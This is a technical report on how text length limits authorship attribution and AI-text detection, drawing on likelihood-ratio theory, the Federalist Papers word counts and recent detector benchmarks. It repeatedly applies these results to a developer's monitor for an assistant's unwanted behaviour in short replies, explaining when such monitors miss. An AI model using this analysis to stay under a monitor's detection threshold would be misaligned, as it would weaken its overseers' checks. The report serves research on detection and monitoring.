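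The spread did not follow the formula either. Averaging 20 times as many tokens should divide the standard deviation by about 4.5, but it fell by a factor of 3.3 for human passages and 2.5 for machine passages. This may be because some passages are harder to predict than others throughout. A passage on an obscure subject, for example, may be hard to predict from beginning to end, and reading more of it does not average that away. If so, even 1,100 tokens may be too few. The separation should therefore be measured on texts of the length the classifier will judge, which for the assistant means replies of about 50 tokens.

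### Evidence as a running total

The same result follows from adding up evidence token by token. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. With the two coins, each head multiplies the ratio in favour of the 60% coin by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Thirty heads in 50 tosses give a ratio of 2.7, 60 in 100 give 7.5, and 240 in 400 give about 3,100.

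Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each toss adds to or subtracts from a running total. On average, the total grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while its random variation grows only with the square root of that number. This also works for text, because the probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as the ideal score for choosing between two sources. A cruder score can at best match its separation of the two sources. Detectors use approximations because nobody knows the exact probabilities.

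In Janga and Zhan's simulated case, each independent token of target text adds an average of 0.25²/2, or about 0.031, to the total. Halving the separation cuts this to a quarter, so the required length quadruples. A typical target text is about 150 times more probable under the target hypothesis than under the innocent one at 298 tokens, but only 2.3 times more probable at 50 tokens.

Information theorists call this average gain the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) used it in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* to describe how the share of missed texts falls with length when the false-positive rate is fixed. For long texts, the share falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the divergence per token. A model that imitates human text better has a smaller divergence, so the share falls more slowly.

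The basic result assumes independent tokens. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) proves that both kinds of error can fall exponentially with text length even when each token depends on all the earlier ones, if the sources remain distinguishable. It also shows that, for some pairs of models, no test can make both errors fall faster than exponentially.

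The exponential rate describes how misses decline as texts become very long, and it underestimates them for short texts. In the simulated case, the detector misses 20% of target texts at 298 tokens, while the exponential term alone would predict 0.7%. The rate leaves out the allowance for false positives, which matters a great deal for brief replies.

The inverse-square rule also appears in Radvand and colleagues' test, which attributes a text to a model if the text's average predictability is within a set tolerance of what that model would produce. Halving the tolerance makes the test stricter, but it then needs about four times as much text to keep the same limit on missed texts. The method works best with direct access to the model's probabilities, and its detection rate then levelled off within 30 to 150 tokens in most tests. Janga and Zhan's 1,100 tokens therefore reflect a weak score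 as well as a hard task.

More text can never make the ideal detector worse, as Schnell points out, but it may not help much, because the extra text may look the same under both hypotheses. A detector that averages over tokens can even get worse. If an unwanted behaviour affects only the first 20 tokens of a reply, and the reply grows to 80 tokens, the separation between the averages falls to a quarter of its original size, but their standard deviation only halves. The developer would do better to score the opening separately.

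### Counting texts instead of tokens

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, asked how many whole texts a detector needs from a single source, such as a social media account. They measured the difference between human and machine writing by total variation, δ, which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text is in the set and the probability that a machine text is. It is 0 if human and machine texts have the same distribution and 1 if humans and machines never produce the same text. When human and machine texts are equally common, the best possible detector has an error rate of (1 − δ)/2 on a single text, so a δ of 0.1 means 45% errors.

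Their target is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine sample scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5. To reach an AUROC of ε, their proof uses

n = (1/δ²) × ln(2/(1 − ε))

where n counts texts and ln is the natural logarithm. With a δ of 0.1, a single text gives an AUROC of at most about 0.6, and the formula says that 369 texts are enough for 0.95. The proof assumes that the best detector always reaches a theoretical upper limit on the AUROC. Without that assumption, the number rises to about 600.

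Chakraborty and colleagues present their result as the number of texts a detector requires, but they prove only that this number is sufficient. The number required can be much smaller. If a feature appears in 60% of target texts and 50% of others, δ is 0.1 and about 130 texts give an AUROC of 0.95. If a feature appears in 10% of target texts and never in others, δ is again 0.1, but 22 texts are enough because a single occurrence identifies the target, much as one "yew" could identify a Twitter user.

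Total variation cannot distinguish these two cases. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) explains that a different measure, the Hellinger divergence, determines the required number of samples to within a constant factor. This divergence is about ten times larger for the rare mark than for the common feature, because it gives more weight to anything that one source almost never produces.

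Chakraborty and colleagues count texts, while Janga and Zhan count tokens, and there is no fixed way to convert between the two. A 50-token reply and a 5,000-token essay each count as one text, but the essay would usually have a much larger δ. The basic bound also assumes that the texts are independent and, as Garland (2026) notes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, that both distributions are known. Chakraborty and colleagues give a second version for dependent texts, in which the number of texts needed rises as the dependence gets stronger.

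Their experiments support the claim that accuracy rises with length, but not the exact rate. Giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the scores were normally distributed and the texts independent, the second text would have raised it to only about 81%, so something else probably contributed to the gain.

### When the classes are far apart

Recognising a language takes far less text than recognising a writer. In *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis*, Pogăcean and Avram (2026) built a classifier for English, German, Dutch, Romanian, Hungarian and Turkish. It counts letters and pairs of letters, compares their proportions with a profile of each language, and raises a language's score when its characteristic accented letters appear, especially in short texts.

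On 260 test texts, accuracy was 84.0% for those under 50 characters, 95.6% for those from 50 to 150, and 100% for those above 150. By the usual rule of thumb, 150 characters are about 37 tokens, so most of the assistant's replies would be long enough. Pogăcean and Avram warn that the perfect score may not carry over to other texts, but they found similar accuracy on about 250,000 sequences from a more varied collection, with 99% to 100% above 150 characters.

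This classifier uses simple features long used in stylometry. It needs so little text because languages differ in the frequency of many letters and letter pairs, and every character is an observation. If the separation in Janga and Zhan's simulated case were ten times as large, the formula would give a minimum of three tokens instead of 298.

Even in language identification, the required length depends on which languages the classifier has to separate. Turkish, which has distinctive letters, was recognised every time in texts under 50 characters, but Dutch only 78% of the time. The most common confusion on short texts was between English and Dutch, which have similar letter frequencies and few accents.

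The same reasoning helps to explain Eder's results with novels. When a classifier chooses among many authors, the amount of text it needs depends on the rival whose style is closest to the true author's, and each added candidate may be closer still. If a novel resembles another author's work more than its own author's other books, the separation has the wrong sign, and more text makes the wrong answer more likely. That would explain books such as *Catriona*, which the classifier got wrong at every length.

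A minimum length such as 1,000 tokens therefore applies only to a particular pair of classes, a particular score and particular error rates. The assistant's developer has to estimate the separation between normal and unwanted replies, rather than take a minimum from a study of novelists or AI-written essays.

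## What happens to style features when a text is very short?

Most counted features don't appear in most short texts. The minimum-length formula therefore doesn't describe them accurately, because it treats every token as one more small observation of the same score.

### One word at three lengths

Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, called "upon" the best single discriminator they had ever found. In their samples, Hamilton used it about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000.

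A Poisson model gives the probability of each possible count of a rare event that happens at a constant average rate. If the expected count is λ, the probability of zero occurrences is e^(−λ). Hamilton's rate of "upon" is 0.003 per word, so for 50 words of his writing λ is 0.003 × 50 = 0.15, and the probability of no "upon" is 86%.

| Length | Expected count, Hamilton | Expected count, Madison | No "upon", Hamilton | No "upon", Madison | Likelihood ratio of an absence, in favour of Madison |
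|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.15 | 0.008 | 86% | 99% | 1.15 |
| 500 words | 1.5 | 0.08 | 22% | 92% | 4.1 |
| 2,000 words | 6 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 72% | about 290 |

The absence of "upon" is strong evidence for Madison in a 2,000-word sample but almost no evidence in a 50-word one. Its presence in 50 words is still strong evidence for Hamilton, since 14% of his samples of that length would contain the word and only 0.8% of Madison's, a ratio of about 17. The average evidence per word is the same at every length, but in 50-word samples nearly all the evidence for Hamilton comes from the one in seven of his samples that contains "upon".

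The assistant's developer would face the same problem. Suppose the unwanted behaviour made some phrase as common as "upon" is in Hamilton's writing, and normal replies almost never contained it. About 11% of unwanted 38-word replies would contain the phrase, and a classifier that relied on it would miss the rest.

Converting counts to rates does not help. One "upon" in 50 words is a rate of 20 per 1,000, more than twice the highest rate in any of the 98 papers that Mosteller and Wallace tabulated. They note that a rate of zero means something different in a 1,000-word paper than in a 3,000-word one, and admit that the simpler of their two analyses ignored this.

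### Why most features are like "upon"

*Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* gives the original form of Zipf's law, in which the second most frequent word in a text occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If the top word makes up 6% of a text, roughly the share of "the" in English, then 50 words should contain it three times, the third most frequent word once, and the hundredth 0.03 times. Of the 150 words that Burrows's Delta originally counted, about 13 would appear in those 50 words, and the rest would have a count of zero.

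These figures are rough because real texts follow Zipf's law only approximately. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 texts, and the best version fitted just over 40% of them.

Even a short text contains many rare words. Rare words are so numerous that a word drawn at random from a text is about as likely to be rare as common, according to *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*. But nobody can predict which rare words will appear, and a classifier that counts words can only use those it has seen in its reference text.

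The most common words appear in most short samples, but their counts do very little to identify the author. In Mosteller and Wallace's data, "to" appears about 41 times per 1,000 words for Hamilton and 35 for Madison. A 50-word sample would therefore contain it 2.0 times on average for Hamilton and 1.8 times for Madison.

### Words come in clusters

The Poisson model assumes that a writer uses a word at the same rate throughout. Mosteller and Wallace checked this by cutting some of the *Federalist Papers* into 247 blocks of about 200 words. For "any", the model predicted that 126.3 of Hamilton's blocks would lack the word, and 125 did. The model also fitted "upon" well, so the table above is probably close to the truth. It fitted "may" and "his" badly, because these words clustered in certain blocks more than the model predicts.

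Topical words cluster far more. If a text has probability p of containing such a word once, the probability of it containing the word twice would be about p² if occurrences were independent. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) cites Kenneth Church's finding that the real figure is closer to p/2. A word found in one text in 100 would therefore appear twice in about one text in 200, rather than one in 10,000. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) found that the effect is generally stronger for rarer words.

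How much a word clusters depends more on its meaning than on its frequency, though. In *Beyond Word Frequency*, Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009) compared "theory" and "also", which were equally common in an online discussion group about evolution. "Theory" was much more clustered, so estimates of its frequency from a small sample would depend heavily on where the sample came from. The most common function words cluster least. In *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014), the Spanish words for "and" and "the" followed the Poisson curve closely.

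Mosteller and Wallace modelled clustering with the negative binomial distribution, which lets a writer's rate of using a word vary from one piece to the next. Absences are more common under this model. With the amount of clustering they estimated for "his", a word that averages one use per 400 words would be missing from 80% of 200-word blocks, compared with 61% under the Poisson model.

The negative binomial model also makes repetitions count for less. Madison used "according" unusually often in *Federalist* No. 39. That word alone gave odds of about 13,600 to 1 in his favour under the Poisson model, but only about 12 to 1 under the negative binomial. A monitor that treats three exclamation marks in one reply as three independent clues overstates the evidence in the same way as the Poisson model.

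### Rare features and overfitting

Sparse features also cause trouble in training. Suppose the developer has 100 unwanted and 100 normal replies as reference text, and counts 1,000 features that each appear, on average, in 2% of both kinds, so none of them is informative. By chance, about seven of them will appear in at least five unwanted replies and in no normal ones. A learning algorithm may overfit by giving large weights to those seven, which will be useless on new replies.

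Mosteller and Wallace measured how much worse their chosen words did on new papers. They used 48 papers to choose 20 words from a list of 117 and set their weights, then tested the result on 48 others. Hamilton's and Madison's average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart on the first set and 4.5 on the second. For a group of rarer words with more specific meanings, including "innovation" and "vigor", the gap fell from 2.7 to 0.9. "Upon" did slightly better on the new papers than on the old ones, because the difference in how often the two men used it was too large to be luck.

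Hamilton used "also" only 26 times in 94,000 words, which is a lot of reference text by the standards of a rare behaviour. If the developer had 500 labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour, totalling about 19,000 words, a word as common as Hamilton's "also" would appear about five times.

In their main analysis, Mosteller and Wallace reduced the problem by effectively adding about ten imaginary uses of each word to both authors' counts. This brings the two authors' estimated rates for a rare word closer together but hardly changes their rates for a common one.

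### What still works in 50 words

Mosteller and Wallace were surprised that a group of eight function words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") provided more evidence than "upon". These common words each provide little evidence, but they are nearly always present, and their contributions add up. *Federalist* No. 55, however, has few of the rarer telltale words, and its common words gave no information, even though it is 2,000 words long. The odds for Madison were only about 80 to 1, the weakest of the twelve disputed papers.

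Character sequences do well because they combine evidence from many different words. A 50-word text has about 270 characters and almost as many overlapping four-character sequences, and a sequence such as "ing_" can come from hundreds of verbs that are each rare. They also tolerate errors. A word count treats "simplistic" and the misspelling "simpilstc" as unrelated, but Stamatatos notes that they share many three-character sequences. In one comparison he cites, only a combination of frequent words and punctuation did better than character sequences.

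The 270 sequences are far from independent, since "_and" and "and_" usually come from the same word. Longer sequences also depend more on the topic. Sequences of whole words are much sparser, because a short text contains hardly any of the possible combinations.

Punctuation appears in nearly every reply. A classifier can record formatting as yes-or-no features, such as whether a reply opens with a greeting or contains a list, so it can record as many of these features for a short reply as for a long one. Some of them, such as the use of lists, may still depend on length.

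Syntactic categories avoid sparsity by grouping words. "Past-tense verb" is a category that most 50-word stories will contain, even if they share no verbs. An experiment with novels in five languages tested how far grammar alone can go. For each language, the classifier had to choose among 20 novels by 20 authors. It worked as follows:

1. A program labelled every word with its part of speech, its grammatical form, and its role in the sentence, and did the same for the word it depends on.
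2. The features were single labels and combinations of two or three labels that applied to at least 5% of words. There were 191 for English and 1,120 for Polish.
3. The experiment built short texts by drawing words at random from each novel, then trained a classifier on 90% of these texts and tested it on the rest.

| Words in each text | English | German | Spanish | Finnish | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
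| 500 | 98% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 200 | 90% | 88% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| 100 | 74% | 77% | 81% | 86% | 88% |
| 50 | 54% | 56% | 62% | 71% | 74% |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time. Each English word counted towards about 17 features, so even in 50-word texts only 5% of the feature counts were zero. The labelling program made many mistakes (four in one 12-token German example), but they seem to have done little harm.

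The accuracies are probably too high for a real 50-word reply. Every author had only one novel, so the classifier may have recognised the book rather than the author, for instance by whether its narrator uses the past tense. The words also came from all over the novel, and each carried information about a second word, so a 50-word text could describe up to 100 words. Finally, two states of the same assistant are likely to differ much less than 19th-century novelists can. James Fenimore Cooper and Mark Twain, for example, were almost four standard deviations apart in their use of phrases like "fought at his side".

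Learned embeddings have no empty entries, but that doesn't give them more evidence from the text. Their advantage probably comes from training on many other writers, which can teach a network that "gonna" and "wanna" belong to the same style even if the reference text contains only one of them. The gain is limited, as the low AuthBench scores on short documents showed.

### Measures that change with length

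Some style measures can be computed for any text but are misleading when used to compare texts of different lengths. The best known is the type-token ratio, a common measure of lexical diversity that divides the number of different words by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because vocabulary grows more slowly than text length, a regularity that *The Brevity Law as a Scaling Law* calls Herdan's or Heaps' law.

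Suppose the number of different words in a writer's texts grows in proportion to text length raised to the power 0.7. A text ten times as long then has only about five times as many different words. If the ratio of different words to total words is 0.8 in a 40-word reply, it will be 0.4 in a 400-word reply by the same writer. A classifier that compared the two ratios would wrongly detect a large difference in style.

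The share of words that occur only once has the same weakness. Researchers have proposed vocabulary measures that correct for text length, such as Yule's K and Honoré's R, but Stamatatos calls the results questionable and considers such measures too unreliable to use alone.

This can also inflate the results of a behavioural monitor. If the assistant's unwanted replies are shorter than its normal ones, the type-token ratio will separate the two groups in testing, but only because it reflects length. The classifier will then miss long unwanted replies and flag short normal ones. Raw counts, such as the number of em dashes in Ding and colleagues' feature set, have the opposite bias because they tend to rise with length. The developer can check for both problems by comparing normal and unwanted replies of the same length.

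### Using only some of the tokens

If many tokens contain little evidence, a detector might do better by ignoring them. Han, Xu and Cai (2026), in *When Less is More*, tried this on AI-written news, stories and answers to questions. Their detector uses a language model to measure how surprising each token is, subtracts how surprising the model predicted it would be, and averages the differences. AI text usually scores lower than human text. In one test, keeping only 40% of the tokens improved detection by more than 15%.

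The tokens they removed were the predictable ones, where the scoring model gave most of the probability to a few candidates. Removing tokens at random made detection worse. The benefit also depended on which model had written the text. These are the AUROC values with GPT-2 XL as the scoring model:

| Source of the AI text | All tokens | Half the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Five older open models (average) | 0.85 | 0.93 |
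| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Claude 4 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Han and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the most predictable fifth of tokens. In news text by Falcon-7B, one of the older models, these tokens had an average score of 0.29, compared with 0.02 for human text. They made the AI text look human, so removing them improved detection. In text by GPT-4o, the average was −0.05, so these tokens were weak evidence that the text was AI-written.

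If the tokens are independent and equally variable, keeping only 40% of them makes the standard deviation of their average about 1.6 times as large. The detector improves only if the gap between the two classes grows by a larger factor.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, used a different selection rule, keeping the tokens to which the scoring model gave the lowest probability. Their detector worked best with about 15% of the tokens. On Reddit posts, this selection raised the average AUROC across 12 models from 0.89 to 0.96, but the AUROC for GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.95 to 0.89. On scientific text by GPT-5, the full method had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for an established detector. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so the token selection may not explain the gap.

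In a 50-token reply, 15% is seven or eight tokens. Guo and colleagues tested texts as short as 50 words and acknowledge that performance can fall on very short ones. The assistant's developer could test filtering on labelled replies of the right length to see whether it helps. But the developer would also have to choose what share of tokens to keep, and that setting is easy to overfit with few labelled examples.

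## How much text does it take to recognise AI writing, or the model behind it?

A classifier trained on thousands of replies from each of several chatbots can identify which one wrote a reply from the first token alone about half the time. A detector without such training, which only has to tell AI writing from human writing, misses nearly four in five AI passages at 50 tokens and two in five at 200. Much of this gap comes from how researchers set up the tests.

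### Five chatbots answering the same prompts

Sun and colleagues worked with five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their main experiment had three steps.

1. They gave every model the same prompts, taken from a large collection of dialogues, and kept 11,000 replies from each.
2. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model. It was a neural text-embedding model with an extra layer that picks one of the five sources.
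3. They tested it on the remaining 1,000 replies per model.

The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. All five models had answered the same prompts, so differences in topic gave it little help. When it had only two models to choose between, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT and DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini and DeepSeek.

When the researchers cut the replies off after a single token, accuracy was still about 50%. It rose as they gave the classifier more text, and began to level off beyond 256 tokens. At 50 tokens, accuracy was still rising.

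A complete reply of 50 tokens differs from a longer reply cut off after 50 tokens because it has to fit a whole answer into that space. Sun and colleagues came closer to testing complete short replies when they told four smaller models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters) to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%, which is still high, but the error rate nearly doubled. A 100-word reply is more than twice as long as the hypothetical assistant's average.

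Telling the models to use plain text, without lists or bold type, lowered accuracy slightly more, to 91.4%. A classifier would lose both kinds of evidence with a customer-service assistant that answers in one or two plain sentences, and its accuracy could fall further than either figure suggests.

The classifier also needed a lot of reference text. With 10 training samples, it was right 40.3% of the time on the four smaller models, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 samples. The classifier was still 88% to 99% accurate when the researchers trained it on one collection of prompts and tested it on another. Two of the four collections came from conversations with real users.

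### What the first token gives away

Chatbots have stock openings. Among the replies that Sun and colleagues print, some begin with "Certainly!" or "Sure!", some begin with "According to the text" or "Based on the text provided", and others go straight to a heading or a list of ingredients. A model that habitually uses one of these openings will use it across unrelated subjects.

Suppose one of five models opens 40% of its replies with "Certainly" and the other four each do so 2% of the time. If the models are equally common, the probability that a reply beginning with "Certainly" comes from the first model is 0.40/(0.40 + 4 × 0.02), or 83%. A reply that begins with "The" may provide almost no evidence of which model wrote it. A classifier with an average accuracy of 50% can therefore be right almost every time on some replies and little better than chance on others, as happened with the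 tweets.

These habits probably come from the last stage of training, in which developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Sun and colleagues report the high accuracy on first tokens for models that have been through this stage. They also found that a classifier could tell a Qwen model from the same model before this stage 96.8% of the time.

The first tokens were the least informative for the GPT-2 detector described earlier, because it had little context from which to predict them. A trained classifier can use these tokens without that context, because it can learn which model tends to start with words like "Certainly".

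The developer could detect the assistant's unwanted behaviour in very short replies if it changed how replies begin. But the opening provides no evidence if the developer makes the assistant start every reply with the same greeting.

### The same method on more similar sources

The five chatbots came from five different companies. Sun and colleagues also tried their method on four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, which were probably trained on much the same data. Accuracy fell to 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The classifier was right 85.5% of the time when choosing between the versions with 14 and 72 billion parameters, but only 63.1% of the time when choosing between those with 14 and 32 billion.

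The next test used a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, at five temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The classifier picked the right temperature 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy at distinguishing between two methods of selecting tokens never exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures are low because the sources differed too little, not because the replies were shortened. The classifier had plenty of reference text and far more than 50 tokens to judge. Temperature is an extreme case, because it changes how often a model picks something other than its most likely token, but not which token is most likely. A change in behaviour might be easier to detect. Even so, detecting a change within one model is harder than detecting that a different company's model is answering.

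### Naming the source without a list

Sun and colleagues' classifier chose from a list that always included the true source. Desai and colleagues gave no list, as in their tests on human authors. They collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 developers, and asked five recent models to name the developer, model family and exact version behind each text.

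| Model doing the naming | Right developer: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right developer: texts from the other eight | Right exact version: all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2 recognised about 98% or more of the texts from each of the three large developers, but it also credited them with many texts from smaller developers. It answered "OpenAI" for 776 texts and was right for 39% of them. When it answered "Anthropic", it was right 51% of the time. A test with only three developers on the list would have hidden those errors.

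Some of the errors seem to reflect real similarities in style. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6 to their developer, Moonshot. It attributed none of the texts by the next release, Kimi K3, to Moonshot, and nearly all of them to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's outputs, a practice called distillation.

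The models might instead have given a familiar name whenever they didn't recognise the source. To check, the researchers measured style with Burrows's Delta, using the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. The closer a model's style was to Claude's rather than GPT's, the more often the models answered Claude (rank correlation 0.85). Distillation can therefore increase the amount of text needed to tell two models apart, because it makes them more similar.

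Fable 5.2 named the exact version more often when that version had been public for longer. It was right for 64% of the texts by the three oldest models, released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It had probably seen little text from the newer models in training, so familiarity with the source mattered, as it did with human authors.

For the texts by the three large developers' models, Desai and colleagues also report accuracy by length:

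| Words | Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 29 | 100% | 100% | 96.6% |
| 500–999 | 301 | 99.3% | 97.7% | 94.7% |
| 1,000–1,499 | 355 | 100% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| 1,500 or more | 288 | 100% | 97.9% | 99.0% |

Length made little difference. Gemini 4 Argon did somewhat better above 1,000 words, but the researchers warn that texts of different lengths also differed in genre and in which model wrote them, so length may not be the only cause. Fable 5.2 made two errors, on texts of 521 and 525 words, which is too few to reveal a trend. The shortest group has only 29 texts, and a model whose true accuracy was 90% would get them all right about one time in 20.

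The table cannot be extended down to 38 words. Half of the texts in the study had more than 1,376 tokens, over 27 times the length of the assistant's average reply. Some of the clues the models mentioned could fit in a short reply, such as Claude's habit of putting spaces around dashes or Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. Others, such as a quiet ending to a story or charitable treatment of the opposing side in an opinion piece, need a longer text.

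### Human or AI, from 10 tokens to 200

Janga and Zhan measured how detection changes with text length for three detectors that need no training on examples of AI writing. Log-likelihood is the GPT-2 detector described earlier. Log-rank also uses GPT-2, but scores each token by its position in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Binoculars compares how well two versions of another model, Falcon-7B, predict a passage.

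1. For human text, they took Wikipedia articles, news stories and Amazon reviews from before chatbots were publicly available.
2. For AI text, they gave the first sentence of each human text to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and asked for a short passage on the same topic.
3. They cut every passage off after 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens.
4. At each length, they chose a threshold that about 5% of human passages would exceed. They then used other passages to measure how much AI text exceeded it.

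These are the shares of AI passages that each detector caught:

| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 30 | 9.7% | 7.4% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

At 10 tokens, log-likelihood and log-rank did worse than flagging 5% of passages at random. On passages as long as the assistant's replies, Binoculars caught about one in five AI passages, and the other two caught about one in ten.

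Detection fell gradually as texts got shorter, rather than dropping steeply below a certain length as Janga and Zhan had expected. These results therefore give developers no natural minimum length to adopt.

Binoculars' result rose so much between 100 and 200 tokens partly because almost none of the longest passages were news. Binoculars did badly on news and much better on reviews. If all three kinds of text had kept equal shares, its result at 200 tokens would have been about 54% instead of 59%.

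The kind of text mattered a great deal at 50 tokens too. Of the AI-written text, Binoculars caught 41.4% of reviews, 13.5% of news and 10.5% of encyclopedia text. Using a single threshold for all three may explain some of this spread. The source model mattered more for log-likelihood, which at 200 tokens caught 61.1% of the Llama passages but only 11.5% of the Mistral ones. A developer who tested a detector on only one model's text could badly misjudge how much text it needs.

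### Detectors trained for the task

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DETECTRL-X*, compared trained and untrained detectors on the same 3.46 million texts, which cover eight languages and six kinds of writing. The AI texts came from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max. To study length, they used complete sentences to build samples of about 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens.

The results are F1 scores, averaged across classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of texts the detector assigns to that class that really belong to it with the share of the class's texts that the detector finds. With two equally common classes, random guessing scores about 50%.

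The best of the trained detectors, a fine-tuned version of the language model mDeBERTa, scored 96% on the shortest samples and nearly 100% on the longest. The untrained detectors scored 45% to 65% on short texts, depending on the language, and 65% to 73% on long ones. So even 64 tokens can contain plenty of evidence about whether a human or an AI wrote them, but the untrained detectors miss much of it.

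An F1 score can make a weak detector look better than it is. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, Binoculars had an F1 score of 66% in the test across all four lengths. If the two classes were equally common and the threshold worked as intended, it caught only about 39% of AI texts. The trained detector's F1 score of 98.9% means it caught about 99%.

The trained detector did worse on texts unlike its training data. It scored 99.96% across the whole collection, 99.3% on text from AI models it had not seen, and 96.0% on unfamiliar kinds of writing, but only 73.4% on texts that the researchers had run through paraphrasing tools.

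Length mattered much more when Wu and colleagues added a third class, human writing that an AI had polished, expanded or condensed. The mDeBERTa detector's score then rose from 66% at 64 tokens to 97% at 512, compared with a gain of only about four points with two classes. Edited text is close to both human and AI writing, so the detector needs a longer sample to recognise it.

### Counted features on longer texts

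Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used a logistic regression, which learns one weight per feature, with only 14 countable features, including sentence length, the share of long words and the share of punctuation. It was right 91.7% of the time on equal numbers of human and AI texts. Accuracy for individual AI models ranged from 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B to 99.1% for the small Qwen 7B. In a separate test on the more recent GPT-5.4-mini, it was 78.6%.

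The classifier was again much weaker on edited text. Its AUROC was 0.97 for telling human writing from fully AI-written text, but 0.80 for telling it from AI-edited text.

These results probably wouldn't carry over to the assistant's replies. The texts included full webpages, research abstracts and stories, and the two most dependable features were lexical diversity and entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses its different words. Both tended to be higher in AI text, but Shan and colleagues acknowledge that both depend on length. The entropy of a 38-word reply cannot exceed about 5.2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 38). If the reply repeats few words, its entropy will be close to that limit whoever wrote it, so it can differ little between sources.

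### Commercial detectors

Commercial detectors can be very accurate on documents of ordinary length. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, tested the company's detector, Pangram 4.1, on 36,427 documents. It caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written ones and flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted for a verdict, caught 97.3% and wrongly flagged one.

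The average document had 751 words, or about 1,000 tokens, as much text as 20 of the assistant's replies. Desai and colleagues cite a 2024 technical report on an earlier Pangram detector as evidence that shorter texts are harder to detect. Results averaged over documents this long cannot show how much accuracy a detector loses at 38 words, so a developer would have to measure that on replies of that length.

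Even at these lengths, the task was harder when an AI had rewritten or polished a human text. Gemini 4 Carbon identified these texts as AI-written 81.3% of the time. Some of the edits were very light; in one group, the median text had only 2% of its words changed.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Four differences in method explain much of the contrast between these results.

A closed list of candidates makes the task easier. If the list has five chatbots and a classifier can rule out four, the fifth must be the answer, even if the reply contains little positive evidence for it. Fable 5.2 had no list, so it could also confuse OpenAI's models with those of a developer that a smaller test would have left out.

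Training matters at least as much. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on 10,000 replies from each source, while Janga and Zhan's detectors used no labelled examples. The assistant's developer can therefore realistically aim for a trained classifier's accuracy at 64 tokens only with enough examples of the unwanted behaviour.

The prompts affect which clues appear. Sun and colleagues let the models answer as chatbots, so the models' stock openings were part of the evidence. Janga and Zhan told the models to reply with the passage alone, and only 43 of 136,408 AI passages began with a title or a preface such as "Okay,". Janga and Zhan's texts also varied widely in subject, and subject affects how predictable a passage is, whoever wrote it. A classifier trained on replies to similar prompts can learn to discount this variation, but an untrained score can't adjust for it.

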